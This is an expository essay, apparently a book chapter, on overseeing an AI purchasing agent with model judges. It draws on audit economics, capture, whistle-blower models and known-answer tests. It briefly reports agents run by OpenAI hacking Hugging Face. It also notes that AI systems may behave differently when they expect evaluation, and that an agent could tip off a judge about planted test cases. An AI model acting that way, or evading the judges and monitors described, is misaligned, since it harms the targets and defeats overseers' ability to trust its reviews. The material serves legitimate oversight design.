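In the simulator, more sign-ups always meant a better edit, but a good glove order can still arrive late. The outside check would therefore also need to change, so that the judge's outside evidence mainly shows what the agent could have known when it ordered, such as the messages on the mail server and the warehouse's record of A's earlier deliveries.

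### A judge that inspects the results

An agent's actions also leave traces that a judge can inspect directly. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, used the same judge model in several ways to look for harm done by agents that operate computers. One version read the record of what the agent did and said. Another did not see that record, but could search but not change the files or websites the agent had worked on. A third could both read the record and search the files or websites.

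The record-reading judge and the searching judge both caught 66 of the 127 real harms. The searching judge alone caught another 33, the record-reading judge alone caught 10, and both missed 18. Together they caught 86 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the searching judge on its own and 60 per cent for the record-reading judge on its own.

The two judges missed different things. In one case the agent replaced the user's payment card with a fake one. The record showed only that the agent had saved a card, while the searching judge found that the user's card was gone. In another case the record showed that the agent had deleted documents, but the searching judge couldn't tell whether they had ever existed. A hospital would face a similar limit, since warehouse records can't show which options the agent considered.

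Giving one judge both sources worked less well than running two judges separately. Across 150 cases, the judge with both the agent's record and the tools used its tools an average of 12.6 times per case, compared with 24.1 for the judge with only the tools. The judge with both caught 69 per cent of the harms, while the two separate judges together caught 77 per cent. The agent's record seems to have led the judge to search less. A hospital could avoid this by having one judge search the mail server and the warehouse records before it sees the agent's reasons.

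The wording of a record can also mislead a judge. Setia and colleagues added a statement to the task that the agent's action was authorised, but kept the action and its result the same. The record-reading judge caught the harm in 4 of 6 runs without the statement and 1 of 6 with it, while the searching judge caught it in all 6 runs in both cases. With so few runs, the drop could be chance.

The searching judge raised false alarms on 14 of 86 harmless cases, compared with 6 for the record-reading judge. Running both judges raised 15 false alarms and cost about 1.7 times as much as giving one judge both sources. These tests also looked for harm such as stolen files, not for poor decisions. Finding a missing payment card is easier than deciding whether a strike notice should have changed an order.

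### When a different judge is a weaker one

A hospital that wants a judge whose errors differ from its agent's may have to accept a less accurate judge. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small models that anyone can download. But on the same test, the small models were right about 66 per cent of the time and the leading models about 89 per cent.

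Combining leading and small models gave mixed results. On one set of 400 comparisons, a panel of six leading and five small models was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on their own. On 300 comparisons from another set, where the leading models had a much smaller advantage, the combined panel did better, at 71.3 per cent against 68.0. Each difference amounts to ten comparisons or fewer.

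The value of a weaker judge also depends on how many good orders it stops. Suppose again that 100 of the agent's 1,000 orders are mistakes, each mistake the judge misses costs 500 dollars, and each good order it stops costs 200. A capable judge with the agent's blind spots misses 70 mistakes and stops 2 per cent of the 900 good orders, which costs 35,000 + 3,600 = 38,600 dollars. A weaker judge with different blind spots misses 40 mistakes but stops 10 per cent of the good orders, which costs 20,000 + 18,000 = 38,000 dollars. The weaker judge saves 15,000 dollars by catching 30 more mistakes, but its extra false alarms cost 14,400.

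A different judge can also know less about the case. A model trained mainly on purchasing contracts might spot an unfair delivery clause that the agent overlooked, but not know that surgeons at this hospital can't use one of the glove types. Giving it the agent's notes would fill the gap but make it depend on the agent again. The hospital could instead have the surgical department write down such facts for both the agent and the judge.

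The hospital can give its most capable judge access to the mail server and the warehouse records, since that access doesn't require a weaker model. It can then use the weaker but different judge to select orders for a manager to examine, without letting that judge stop them. If each examination takes ten minutes of the manager's time, a false alarm would cost 50 dollars instead of 200. The weaker judge's 90 false alarms in the example would cost 4,500 dollars instead of 18,000, though the manager would also have to spend time on the 60 real mistakes it found.

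## How the reviewed party gains influence over its reviewer

Suppose the hospital lets the agent's developer choose the judge from three models. From the same delivery records, the models estimate supplier A's risk of delay at 6, 8 and 10 per cent. The break-even risk is 7.5 per cent, so the developer picks the first model, and every order from A counts as sound. The developer has determined the verdicts by choosing the judge, even though all three estimates were honest and nobody paid a bribe.

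This is capture, in which the reviewed party gains systematic influence over its reviewer's verdicts. If the hospital had drawn the first model by lot, the low estimate would have been an honest error, because the developer would not have influenced it. Errors that the reviewer shares with the agent can favour the agent just as consistently, but they come from similar training rather than influence. Open collusion, such as a payment for a mild report, is one form of capture, but capture doesn't require an agreement. To tell capture from error, the hospital can remove the developer's influence and see whether the reviewer becomes stricter. If the reviewer was merely mistaken, it will keep making the same mistakes.

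The economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* made capture a central topic in the study of regulation. It argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit. Each firm has a lot of money at stake in a rule, while each customer loses too little to fight it. The hospital has a similar imbalance, because the developer cares about every verdict on its agent, while the surgeons who use the gloves will probably never read one.

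A developer can influence a judge through at least five things:

| What the developer controls | What it can do without asking for a false verdict |
|---|---|
| Appointment | Pick the most lenient candidate and replace any judge that turns strict |
| Payment | Pay too little to cover a search of the mail server |
| Access and records | Open some files and not others, or limit the review to certain dates |
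| Retaliation | Shut out a critical reviewer or turn other clients against it |
| The standard | Persuade the hospital to price a late delivery at 10,000 dollars instead of 20,000 |

A developer can change a judge's verdicts by changing the standard, even if it can't influence the judge in any other way. At a 10 per cent risk of delay, the lower price makes A cheaper than B, so the judge, correctly applying the standard in force, approves orders that it would have condemned the week before.

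### Outbidding a bribe

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) studies organisations in which a principal pays a supervisor to report on an agent. In one example, a production engineer samples a worker's output and counts the faulty pieces, while the owner sees only that the worker delivered. If the owner can see every payment, the owner can get honest reports cheaply by basing the worker's pay on the engineer's report and paying the engineer a fixed wage, so that the engineer gains nothing by lying.

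A fixed wage gives the engineer no reason to lie, but it stops working once the worker can secretly reward the engineer, who has no reason to refuse. In this example no other pay scheme works, and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer. The problem is less severe if the owner later observes something that depends on quality, such as customers' complaints, because the engineer's pay can then depend on it too.

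Tirole expected most hidden rewards to be something other than money. He also argued that long relationships make secret deals easier to enforce, and saw this as a reason organisations use consulting firms and move civil servants between posts.

Tirole's published version of 1986, and the theory of regulatory capture that he and Jean-Jacques Laffont published in 1991, give the principal a better chance. They assume that the supervisor can hide evidence but not forge it. The principal can then prevent collusion by paying for evidence, as long as

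reward for reporting the evidence ≥ what the largest possible bribe is worth to the supervisor

Suppose a finding against the agent would cost its developer 5,000 dollars. The developer would pay up to 5,000 dollars to suppress it, but has to disguise the payment, perhaps as a speaking engagement that is worth only 60 cents to the reviewer for each dollar spent. The largest bribe is then worth 3,000 dollars to the reviewer, so the hospital has to offer the reviewer at least 3,000 dollars for a proven finding. If better disclosure rules make favours so awkward that they are worth only 20 cents per dollar, a reward of 1,000 dollars is enough.

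The hospital could also reduce what the developer has at stake. If a finding costs the developer only 2,000 dollars, a reward of 1,200 dollars outweighs the bribe, but the developer then has less reason to improve the agent. Laffont and Tirole found the same trade-off in regulated industries, where the threat of capture can justify weaker incentives for the firm.

Rewarding a reviewer for findings is risky when the reviewer can invent them. A strike notice on the hospital's own mail server is hard to forge, but a reviewer can easily raise an estimate of A's risk from 7 to 10 per cent. For such estimates, the hospital can use random rechecks instead. Suppose a second reviewer repeats one review in five and always recognises a false report, and a first reviewer caught lying loses a contract worth 20,000 dollars. The expected cost of lying is then 4,000 dollars, which is more than the bribe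 is worth.

Rechecks also help against a subtler deal, in which the reviewer accepts a payment in advance to stop looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from a supervisor misreporting what they found. A reviewer who never opened the mail server can truthfully say that they saw no strike notice. A reward for evidence can tempt that reviewer to look, but only a recheck shows that they didn't.

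When the reviewer is a language model, the developer can influence it through the people who select it, write its instructions and renew its contract. Unlike the model, these people can benefit from favors such as speaking engagements.

### Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

The best test of these ideas comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants hired and paid private audit firms, which visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent their reports to the plant and the state regulator.

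Under the system's safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly 200 to 300 dollars. That was less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

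Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. Their experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions over two years. They chose 233 of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
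- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. Half of these visits took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

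Late in the second year, the same colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. This showed how honest ordinary audits were. The auditors had reported about 85 per cent of the readings as within the legal limits, but when the colleges repeated them, about 56 per cent were.

The auditors made up readings that would attract little attention. For particles in chimney smoke, 73 per cent of their readings lay between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When the readings were repeated, only 19 per cent fell in that range and 59 per cent were over the limit. The repeated readings ruled out the possibility that plants were cleaning their smoke just enough to pass, or that industry had influenced the regulator to set a limit that plants could easily meet.

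The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but did not end them. Auditors at these plants still put 39 per cent of their smoke readings in the narrow band, whereas 14 per cent of the repeated readings fell there.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at one under the old. Poor equipment or training would have affected its work at both plants, so the difference suggests capture rather than incompetence. A stricter comparison that also accounted for actual pollution found a difference in the same direction, but the estimate was too imprecise to be conclusive.

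About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one. Water pollution fell by 0.30, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which also faced the harshest penalties. Many of them were still over the limit afterwards, so the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. Part of the average effect comes from a few extremely high readings under the old system, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11.

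Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If auditors are only paid more, they can still take bribes. With rechecks alone, an auditor who wants the plant's business next year still benefits from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment alone does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements. There is some separate evidence for paying auditors by accuracy, since reported pollution at the plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when those payments began. But the payments began for all of these plants at once, so something else could have caused part of the increase.

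The regulator had intended to change its rules in response, according to *Truth telling third party audits and response*, a summary by 3ie, which helped fund the research.

A hospital could copy most of this. It could approve several judges, draw one by lot for each batch of orders, pay the judge from its own budget and have another judge repeat one review in five. The second judge would need its own access to the mail server and the warehouse records, just as the colleges took their own samples. Repeat reviews would be harder to interpret than repeat pollution measurements, because two honest judges can disagree about whether a strike notice mattered. Tying pay to agreement on such questions may teach judges to guess each other's opinions, so it would be safer to tie pay to facts that a second judge can confirm, such as whether the agent opened the notice.

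### When the reviewer is afraid to report

A developer that can't appoint or pay the reviewer may still be able to punish it. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models a principal who relies on a monitor to report a misbehaving agent. The principal first announces how often it will investigate after an accusation and how often after an all-clear. The agent then decides whether to misbehave and what punishment to threaten the monitor with. The agent never sees the monitor's report, only whether an investigation follows.

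The seemingly natural policy of investigating whenever the monitor makes an accusation, and only then, makes each investigation proof that the monitor spoke. The agent can therefore threaten to punish the monitor severely if an investigation begins. The monitor stays silent, so no investigation begins and the agent never has to carry out the threat.

The remedy is to investigate some of the time after an all-clear. An investigation then no longer proves that the monitor reported anything, and the agent has to punish even a silent monitor or let the threat lose its force. Chassang and Padró i Miquel illustrate their model with payoffs that also fit the hospital. In thousands of dollars, suppose that:

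- The developer gains 5 by keeping strike notices out of the agent's file. If the hospital investigates, a developer that did this loses 10 and an honest one loses nothing.
- An outside reviewer knows whether the developer is cheating. An investigation of a cheating developer is worth 4 to the reviewer after an accusation and 1 after an all-clear. An investigation of an honest developer costs the reviewer 2, so the reviewer has no reason to accuse one falsely.
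- The developer can harm the reviewer, for example by turning other clients away, but each 1 of harm costs the developer 20.

If the hospital investigates every accusation and never investigates otherwise, the developer can silence the reviewer by threatening it with a loss of just over 4. The developer would lose more than 80 by carrying out the threat, but it never has to because the reviewer stays silent.

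If the hospital also investigates 6 per cent of all-clears, the developer's threat has to be weighed against that risk. For the reviewer, reporting is worth 4 minus the threatened harm, and staying silent is worth 0.06 × (1 − harm), because an investigation may happen anyway. The developer has to threaten harm of about 4.19 to make silence the better choice. With a 6 per cent chance of investigation, its expected loss is 0.06 × (10 + 20 × 4.19), or about 5.6, which is more than it gains by cheating.

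| Share of all-clears investigated | Harm needed to silence the reviewer | Expected cost of silencing | Developer's net gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 4.03 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 6% | 4.19 | 5.6 | −0.6 |

Letting the reviewer speak would be even worse for a cheating developer, because an investigation would then be certain and the developer would lose 10. The developer does best to be honest at 6 per cent but still cheats at 1 per cent, so a very low rate isn't enough.

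In the model, a hospital also benefits from ignoring some accusations, but with these numbers the benefit is small. To deter cheating, it has to investigate at least 5.4 per cent of all-clears if it acts on every accusation, and 5.2 per cent if it acts on half of them. Most of the protection comes from investigations that no accusation triggered.

Anonymity offers little protection when only a few people could have known what was reported. Chassang and Padró i Miquel make this point in a later version of the paper, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2014), using the example of a fraudulent firm's outside accountant. If only one reviewer has access to the agent's files, the developer will know who complained.

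The same reasoning makes a lack of complaints hard to interpret, because it can mean good behaviour or successful threats. The paper suggests first investigating enough all-clears that reviewers start to complain, and then raising the investigation rates for accusations and all-clears in proportion. A body that oversees many hospitals could go from investigating 20 per cent of accusations and 4 per cent of all-clears to 50 and 10 per cent. The ratio stays at five to one, so reviewers have the same reasons to speak or keep quiet as before. If the number of accusations then changes, some developers must have changed their behaviour.

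The model has practical limits. It requires that both sides be believed when they announce what they will do, and a hospital under pressure to save money may quietly stop investigating all-clears. If investigations also hurt honest developers, more investigations can make honesty less worthwhile. A reviewer with a grudge also gets the same cover as an honest one. The argument is mathematical and is supported by anecdotes, not by an experiment like Gujarat's.

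### Outside review of AI developers

An AI company that invites outsiders to examine its systems can influence them through all five channels. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a joint analysis of the agents' behaviour alongside OpenAI's own report.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI chose METR and Redwood to do the analysis and limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the analysis they produced, gives a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude OpenAI's handling of the incident after 13 July, for which the public has OpenAI's own report.

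METR did the investigation without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondhand summary. Money therefore seems to have been less of a source of influence, but somebody still has to pay the investigators' salaries, and unpaid work is hard to repeat for every incident.

OpenAI also controlled access. Wijk and colleagues worked on its premises for a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact their text. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. This statement is useful because it commits three named people to a claim about what readers can't see. But readers can't check it, and it can't cover material that OpenAI never showed the reviewers.

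All of this shows how OpenAI could have influenced the findings, but it is not evidence that OpenAI did so. Its most important means of influence may be deciding whether to invite METR again. METR had also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 the previous year, before that model's release. A reviewer that depends on a developer for access to future models risks losing that access if it writes a harsh report, even if nobody makes a threat.

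Outsiders can also depend on the developer for facts. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its GPT-5 results were not misleading. These answers are the reviewed party's own account, like the reasons the purchasing agent gives for its orders. They may well have been true, and a company takes a risk when it puts a false answer in writing. The Hugging Face incident had outside evidence that most reviews lack, because the victim also kept records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a forensic analysis in which Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions.

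### Close access or distance

Evaluators have a reason to work closely with a developer, because the evidence is inside the company. Without access, METR and Redwood would have had little beyond what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish. An evaluator who works at the company for months can also see how it normally operates, while an invited visitor may see only what the company has prepared. Duflo and colleagues noted this risk in Gujarat, where auditors arranged their visits in advance and a plant could run its pollution-control equipment just for that day.

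The argument for keeping a reviewer at a distance from the reviewed party is that people who work together for a long time come to depend on each other. Tirole's argument about long relationships applies directly to an evaluator who works in the developer's office. Some psychologists go further and argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try.

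The Gujarat audits suggest that a reviewer can have both familiarity with an industry and distance from the companies it reviews. The auditors under the new system visited the same plants and took the same kinds of samples as before. Their distance came from who appointed them, who paid them and who checked their work. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. Their familiarity with the industry did not prevent this, which also counts against the strongest version of the psychological argument.

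For an AI developer, the equivalent would be an evaluator with deep access whom someone other than the developer assigns, pays and rotates. A law, or a contract that the developer can't cancel after a bad report, would have to guarantee that access. Some investigations should also start without a complaint or a public incident, so that an investigation doesn't identify whoever raised the alarm.

### Licensed private regulators

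Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a larger role for private reviewers. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. It would then license private regulators that can show they achieve those outcomes, and require companies to buy services from one of them. Hadfield and Clark expect competition among the regulators to encourage better methods of supervision than a government could develop itself.

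Hadfield and Clark's proposal addresses the last of the five channels, control of the standard. Governments often leave the technical details of AI rules to standards bodies outside government. Hadfield and Clark object that many of these details involve choices about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for efficiency, and that relying too heavily on industry takes those choices away from accountable public officials. Under their plan, the government makes the choices and the private regulator works out how to enforce them. Readers should know that Clark works for Anthropic, an AI developer that such a regulator might supervise, although this doesn't refute the argument.

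The reviewed party gains influence mainly by choosing and paying its reviewer. A company that buys its regulator's services can look for a lenient one, and under Gujarat's old system plants also chose and paid their licensed auditors. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to audit the private regulators and withhold licences from those that miss the required outcomes. Gujarat's regulator could withdraw certificates too, but it considered the audits so unreliable that it barely read them. The threat of losing a licence or certificate is credible only if the government takes its own measurements, as the engineering colleges did.

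Judging regulators by outcomes is feasible for fraudulent bank payments, which are common enough to count. It is much harder for a rare disaster, because a lax regulator and a strict one may both go years without an accident. The government would then have to repeat a random share of the regulators' inspections instead. It could also assign regulators to companies at random, which would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. But the regulators would then have less reason to compete for customers, and Hadfield and Clark count on that competition to produce better methods.

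## Who checks the evaluator

A government that repeats some of its regulators' inspections is an evaluator too, and its own inspectors can make mistakes or accept favours. So can the hospital's second judge and the manager who hears appeals. This suggests an argument against trusting any review at all:

1. Every evaluator can make mistakes or come under someone's influence.
2. Nobody should rely on such an evaluator unless something else checks it.
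3. Whatever checks an evaluator is itself an evaluator.
4. So every evaluator needs another behind it, the series never ends, and nobody should rely on any of them.

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) notes that no society has an infinite supply of guardians. Letting each guardian watch several others doesn't help much, because each can watch only so many. But Hurwicz thinks Juvenal was too pessimistic, and each step of the argument has a weakness.

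### Guardians fit to be trusted

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells Socrates that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. This rejects the first premise, at least for well-chosen guardians. Hurwicz partly agrees. He believes there are people, whom he calls intervenors, whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power, money or respect to make lower-level guardians behave. He suspects they are rare.

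Whoever intervenes needs power as well as ethics. An honest clerk who sees that the judge never opens the mail server can't change anything if nobody listens to clerks. Honesty doesn't prevent errors, since an honest manager can still estimate supplier A's risk of delay at 5 per cent when it is 10.

The hospital also has to work out whether a judge is trustworthy, and the best evidence is a long series of verdicts that somebody has checked. A good record lets the hospital check less often. That trust is easier to lose with a model than with a person, because the developer can replace the model overnight, and the good record then applies only to the old version.

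### Guards who watch one another

The argument tacitly assumes that no guard may be watched by an earlier one. Hurwicz imagines three guards. The first watches the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. Every guard is then watched, so no fourth is needed. The circle works only if being watched makes the guards behave honestly, and it fails if all three agree to split the treasure.

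In *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable*, Bohren and Kravitz (2013) calculate what a circle like this costs. In their example, a firm pays temporary workers to check whether images uploaded to its website are obscene. Looking at an image takes 2 cents' worth of a worker's time, and 5 per cent of images are obscene. The firm can't see whether a worker looked, and it can't fine workers, only withhold their pay.

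The firm gives each image to two workers and pays them only if their answers match. A worker who approves an image without looking still matches a careful colleague 95 per cent of the time. Looking raises the chance of being paid by only 5 percentage points, so it is worth 2 cents of effort only if the wage is at least 40 cents. With two workers, each image costs the firm 80 cents, forty times the cost of the effort of checking it once.

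Grouping the images makes this much cheaper. If a worker gets ten images and is paid only when all the answers the firm compares match, approving everything unseen becomes risky. When the firm compares all ten, that approach earns payment only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10). The cost falls to just under 10 cents an image.

Neither worker supervises the other. As Bohren and Kravitz put it, "the monitor of the monitor is the monitored". They also find that appointing some workers as specialised monitors would cost more, because the worker who works on an image first would know that a monitor only sometimes repeats it, and would need a higher wage to keep from guessing.

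The calculation assumes that the other worker looked at the work. If both approve everything without looking, their answers always match and the firm pays them both. Two AI judges can produce the same result without colluding, because models often make the same mistakes. Comparing similar models with each other mainly shows the hospital how consistent they are. To find out whether they are right, the hospital needs a check from outside the group.

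### Checks that are not judgements

The third premise is that every check is an evaluator. Hurwicz gives a counterexample from car parks, where a device slashes the tyres of anyone who drives out through the wrong exit, so no guard has to decide anything. The hospital has similar devices, such as a program that blocks any order over the spending limit.

Somebody still chose the spending limit and wrote the program, and may have done it badly, like whoever wrote the PROCTOR software that filled in missing ratings. But a fixed rule is easier to check than a judge. A person can read and test the program once, and because it treats every order the same way, the hospital has to check it again only when someone changes it. However, few questions about a purchase are as simple as comparing a price with a limit. For example, no fixed rule can determine whether an agent took a rumour of a strike seriously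 enough.

Actual outcomes can also help check the judge. The warehouse's delivery dates can test the judge's estimates of risk, just as they test the agent's forecasts, without anyone giving a second opinion on the orders. But they test the estimates only as a whole, because a single late delivery proves very little.

### A person at the end

Another way to end the series is to give someone the final decision. Hurwicz uses the example of a law that corrupt officials fail to enforce. If the officials' supervisors are elected, voters can remove those supervisors, who therefore have a reason to make the officials do their jobs. The voters don't need to be especially virtuous, because the law protects them and they want it enforced.

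Self-interest can work without elections too. In another of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Senior judicial officials then set up a sting that led to arrests. The case helped these officials' careers and protected them from blame for the corruption. Hurwicz doesn't claim that self-interest always has this effect, and he cites Prohibition as a law that the authorities never managed to enforce.

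The hospital's board can act as the voters, since it can dismiss the judge and has to answer for the hospital's spending. But having the final say doesn't ensure that the board decides well. If the judge approves nearly everything and the board receives only one figure a month from it, such as "97 per cent of orders sound", the board has no reason to act. Whoever has the final say needs some evidence that doesn't come from the judge, and a sting is one way to get it.

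### Testing the monitor with arranged mistakes

Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) builds a sting operation into a contract that gives a monitor a reason to look, even when looking takes effort and nobody else can see what the monitor saw. The 2010 working paper of the same name uses a restaurant as an example. Ann, the owner, pays Bob to compare the money in the till with the night's bills. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to count the money. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one every night without counting.

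Ann's solution is to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he can't be sure of his pay unless he counts.

A simplified case shows how much this costs. Suppose a monitor earns w for a correct report and nothing for a wrong one, looking costs the monitor c, and mistakes occur only when the employer arranges them, in a share q of cases. If q is less than half, a monitor who doesn't look does best to report "no mistake" every time, which is correct in a share 1 − q of cases. On average, each choice is worth:

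looking: w − c

not looking: (1 − q) × w

So the monitor looks only if

q × w ≥ c

If the employer plants a mistake in 5 per cent of cases and looking costs the monitor 1 dollar, the monitor must earn at least 20 dollars per correct report for looking to be worth as much as guessing that there is no mistake. At 10 dollars, looking would be worth 9 dollars and guessing 9.50. The same calculation gives the 40-cent wage for checking images, since 2 cents divided by 0.05 is 40 cents.

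Rahman has a cheaper version that pays more for the rarer answer. With the same figures, the employer pays 20 dollars for correctly reporting an arranged mistake but only about 1.05 for correctly reporting that there was none. A monitor who always gives the same answer without looking earns 1 dollar on average, whichever answer it is. Looking earns 2 dollars on average and costs 1, which leaves the monitor with the same 1 dollar, so slightly higher payments make looking the better choice. The employer's average payment falls from 20 dollars a case to 2.

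Rarer tests require bigger prizes. If the employer arranges a mistake in only 1 per cent of cases, the prize for correctly reporting one has to be 100 dollars. In theory, the employer can make the tests as rare as it likes by raising the prize, but a real employer's budget limits how large the prize can be.

The contract ends the regress because Ann took the money herself, so she knows whether Bob was right without a second monitor. Rahman also considers how a monitor might depart from instructions in ways no test could reveal. If a shortcut never changes the monitor's reports, whatever the worker does, the reports still expose the worker's misconduct just as well, and the employer has no reason to prevent the shortcut. The same reasoning applies to any further shortcut the monitor might take from there, and the series stops if the number of possible actions is limited.

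Ann may also need checking, since she could avoid paying Bob by lying about whether she took the money. Rahman's main results assume that everyone can verify what the employer arranged. The hospital could meet this condition by publishing a hash of each test's correct answer before the judge rules, as an agent can do with its forecasts.

The contract is weakest when the worker and the monitor talk. In Rahman's general example, the employer sometimes secretly tells a worker called Friday to shirk, and a monitor called Robinson has to report whether Friday worked. If Friday tells Robinson about his instructions, Robinson can give the correct answer without looking, and both can avoid effort. A different set of payments removes Friday's reason to tell Robinson the truth, but it can't stop Robinson from buying the information. Rahman finds that adding a second worker would allow payments that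 withstand such deals.

### Known-answer cases for a model judge

A model judge doesn't collect wages, so only the test in Rahman's contract carries over. To run it, the hospital places known-answer cases, whose right verdicts it already knows, among the real ones. Rahman lists several ways people have been tested like this. Airport security managers insert pictures of bombs into the images on inspectors' screens, and police departments have left wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see if they hand them in.

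Because the judge reads only records, the hospital can test it without placing a bad order. It might copy the file of a sound order and add a public strike notice, so that the agent appears to have read the notice and ignored it. Rahman makes a similar point about Friday, whose secret shirking wastes some work. There would be no waste if the employer could ask him to do something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of his socks.

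The hospital can test a judge on known-answer cases, in which someone has deliberately planted mistakes. Planting a mistake is easier than finding one, so the person who writes the cases can be less skilled at judging than the judge being tested. This avoids the regress of needing a better judge to check each judge.

The cases need some care:

- They should include sound orders as well as mistakes. Otherwise a judge that condemned everything would get full marks.
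- They should look like real cases wherever the judge might look. If the judge searches the mail server, the false strike notice has to be there as well as in the file.
- There have to be enough of them. A judge that catches all of 60 planted mistakes could still be missing about 5 per cent of such mistakes in general.
- The learner should never see them, because the agent would then train on decisions it did not make.

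The judge must not be able to tell which cases are tests. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey of how safety changes as AI systems modify themselves, warn that systems may behave differently when they expect an evaluation. A judge that recognised the planted files could review them more carefully than the rest. The agent could also reveal which files were planted. Friday, for example, knows which orders it placed, so if it can message the judge, it can point out the ones it doesn't recognise.

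Bohren and Kravitz argue that checking workers with known-answer cases is less efficient than comparing their answers with each other's, because a firm learns nothing new from an image it has already classified. Suppose two workers each get ten images and the firm wants to check two of each worker's answers. If it uses images with known answers, the workers classify 16 new images. If it gives both workers the same two new images and compares their answers, they classify 18.

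The extra cost is easier to justify when the workers are AI judges, because agreement between two models is weak evidence that they are right. The hospital could use both methods, comparing two judges on most orders and adding some known-answer cases to find out how often the judges are right when they agree. But known-answer cases cover only the mistakes that hospital staff thought of. If none of the staff know that a certain type of glove tears easily, they won't write a case about it.

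### What added levels buy

The hospital can rely on a judge for glove orders but not for surgical equipment, although the second premise treats reliance as all or nothing. It can also accept a judge whose remaining mistakes cost less than another check would. It then needs to know how many mistakes each further level of review would remove.

Suppose the agent makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 orders. Ten of them are invisible to every level, perhaps because the record leaves out the fact that matters. Each level catches 80 per cent of the visible mistakes that reach it:

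mistakes left after n levels = 10 + 90 × 0.2ⁿ

| Levels of review | Mistakes left | Caught by the last level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 28 | 72 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 10.1 | 0.6 |

So the hospital doesn't need an infinite series to get most of the benefit, but even an infinite series would leave ten mistakes. The example also assumes, optimistically, that the second level is as good at catching what the first one missed as the first was at catching ordinary mistakes. If the levels use similar models, the mistakes that get past the first will often get past the second too.

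Each level can also stop good orders. Suppose every level stops 2 per cent of the good orders that reach it, a missed mistake costs 500 dollars and a stopped good order costs 200 dollars. The second level then saves 7,200 dollars by catching 14.4 mistakes and costs about 3,500 dollars by stopping good orders. The third costs about as much as the second but saves only about 1,400 dollars, so the hospital should use only two levels.

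New evidence can help catch more mistakes than another level of review. If access to the mail server made five of the ten invisible mistakes visible, two levels would leave 8.8 mistakes uncaught. Without that access, at least ten would remain, however many levels were added.

### When the judge changes too

A check made in January may no longer hold in June if the judge has changed. Gong and colleagues call a change in the criteria for judging updates "evaluator drift". *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), another survey, adds that when a system can revise its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect only a change in what the score measures.

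Suppose the judge found 70 per cent of the agent's orders sound in January and 86 per cent in June. The agent may have improved, the judge may have become more lenient, or both. The hospital can find out if it kept frozen copies of both agents and both judges. It gives the two agents the same set of test orders and has each judge rule on all the results:

| | January's judge | June's judge |
|---|---|---|
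| January's agent | 70% | 82% |
| June's agent | 74% | 86% |

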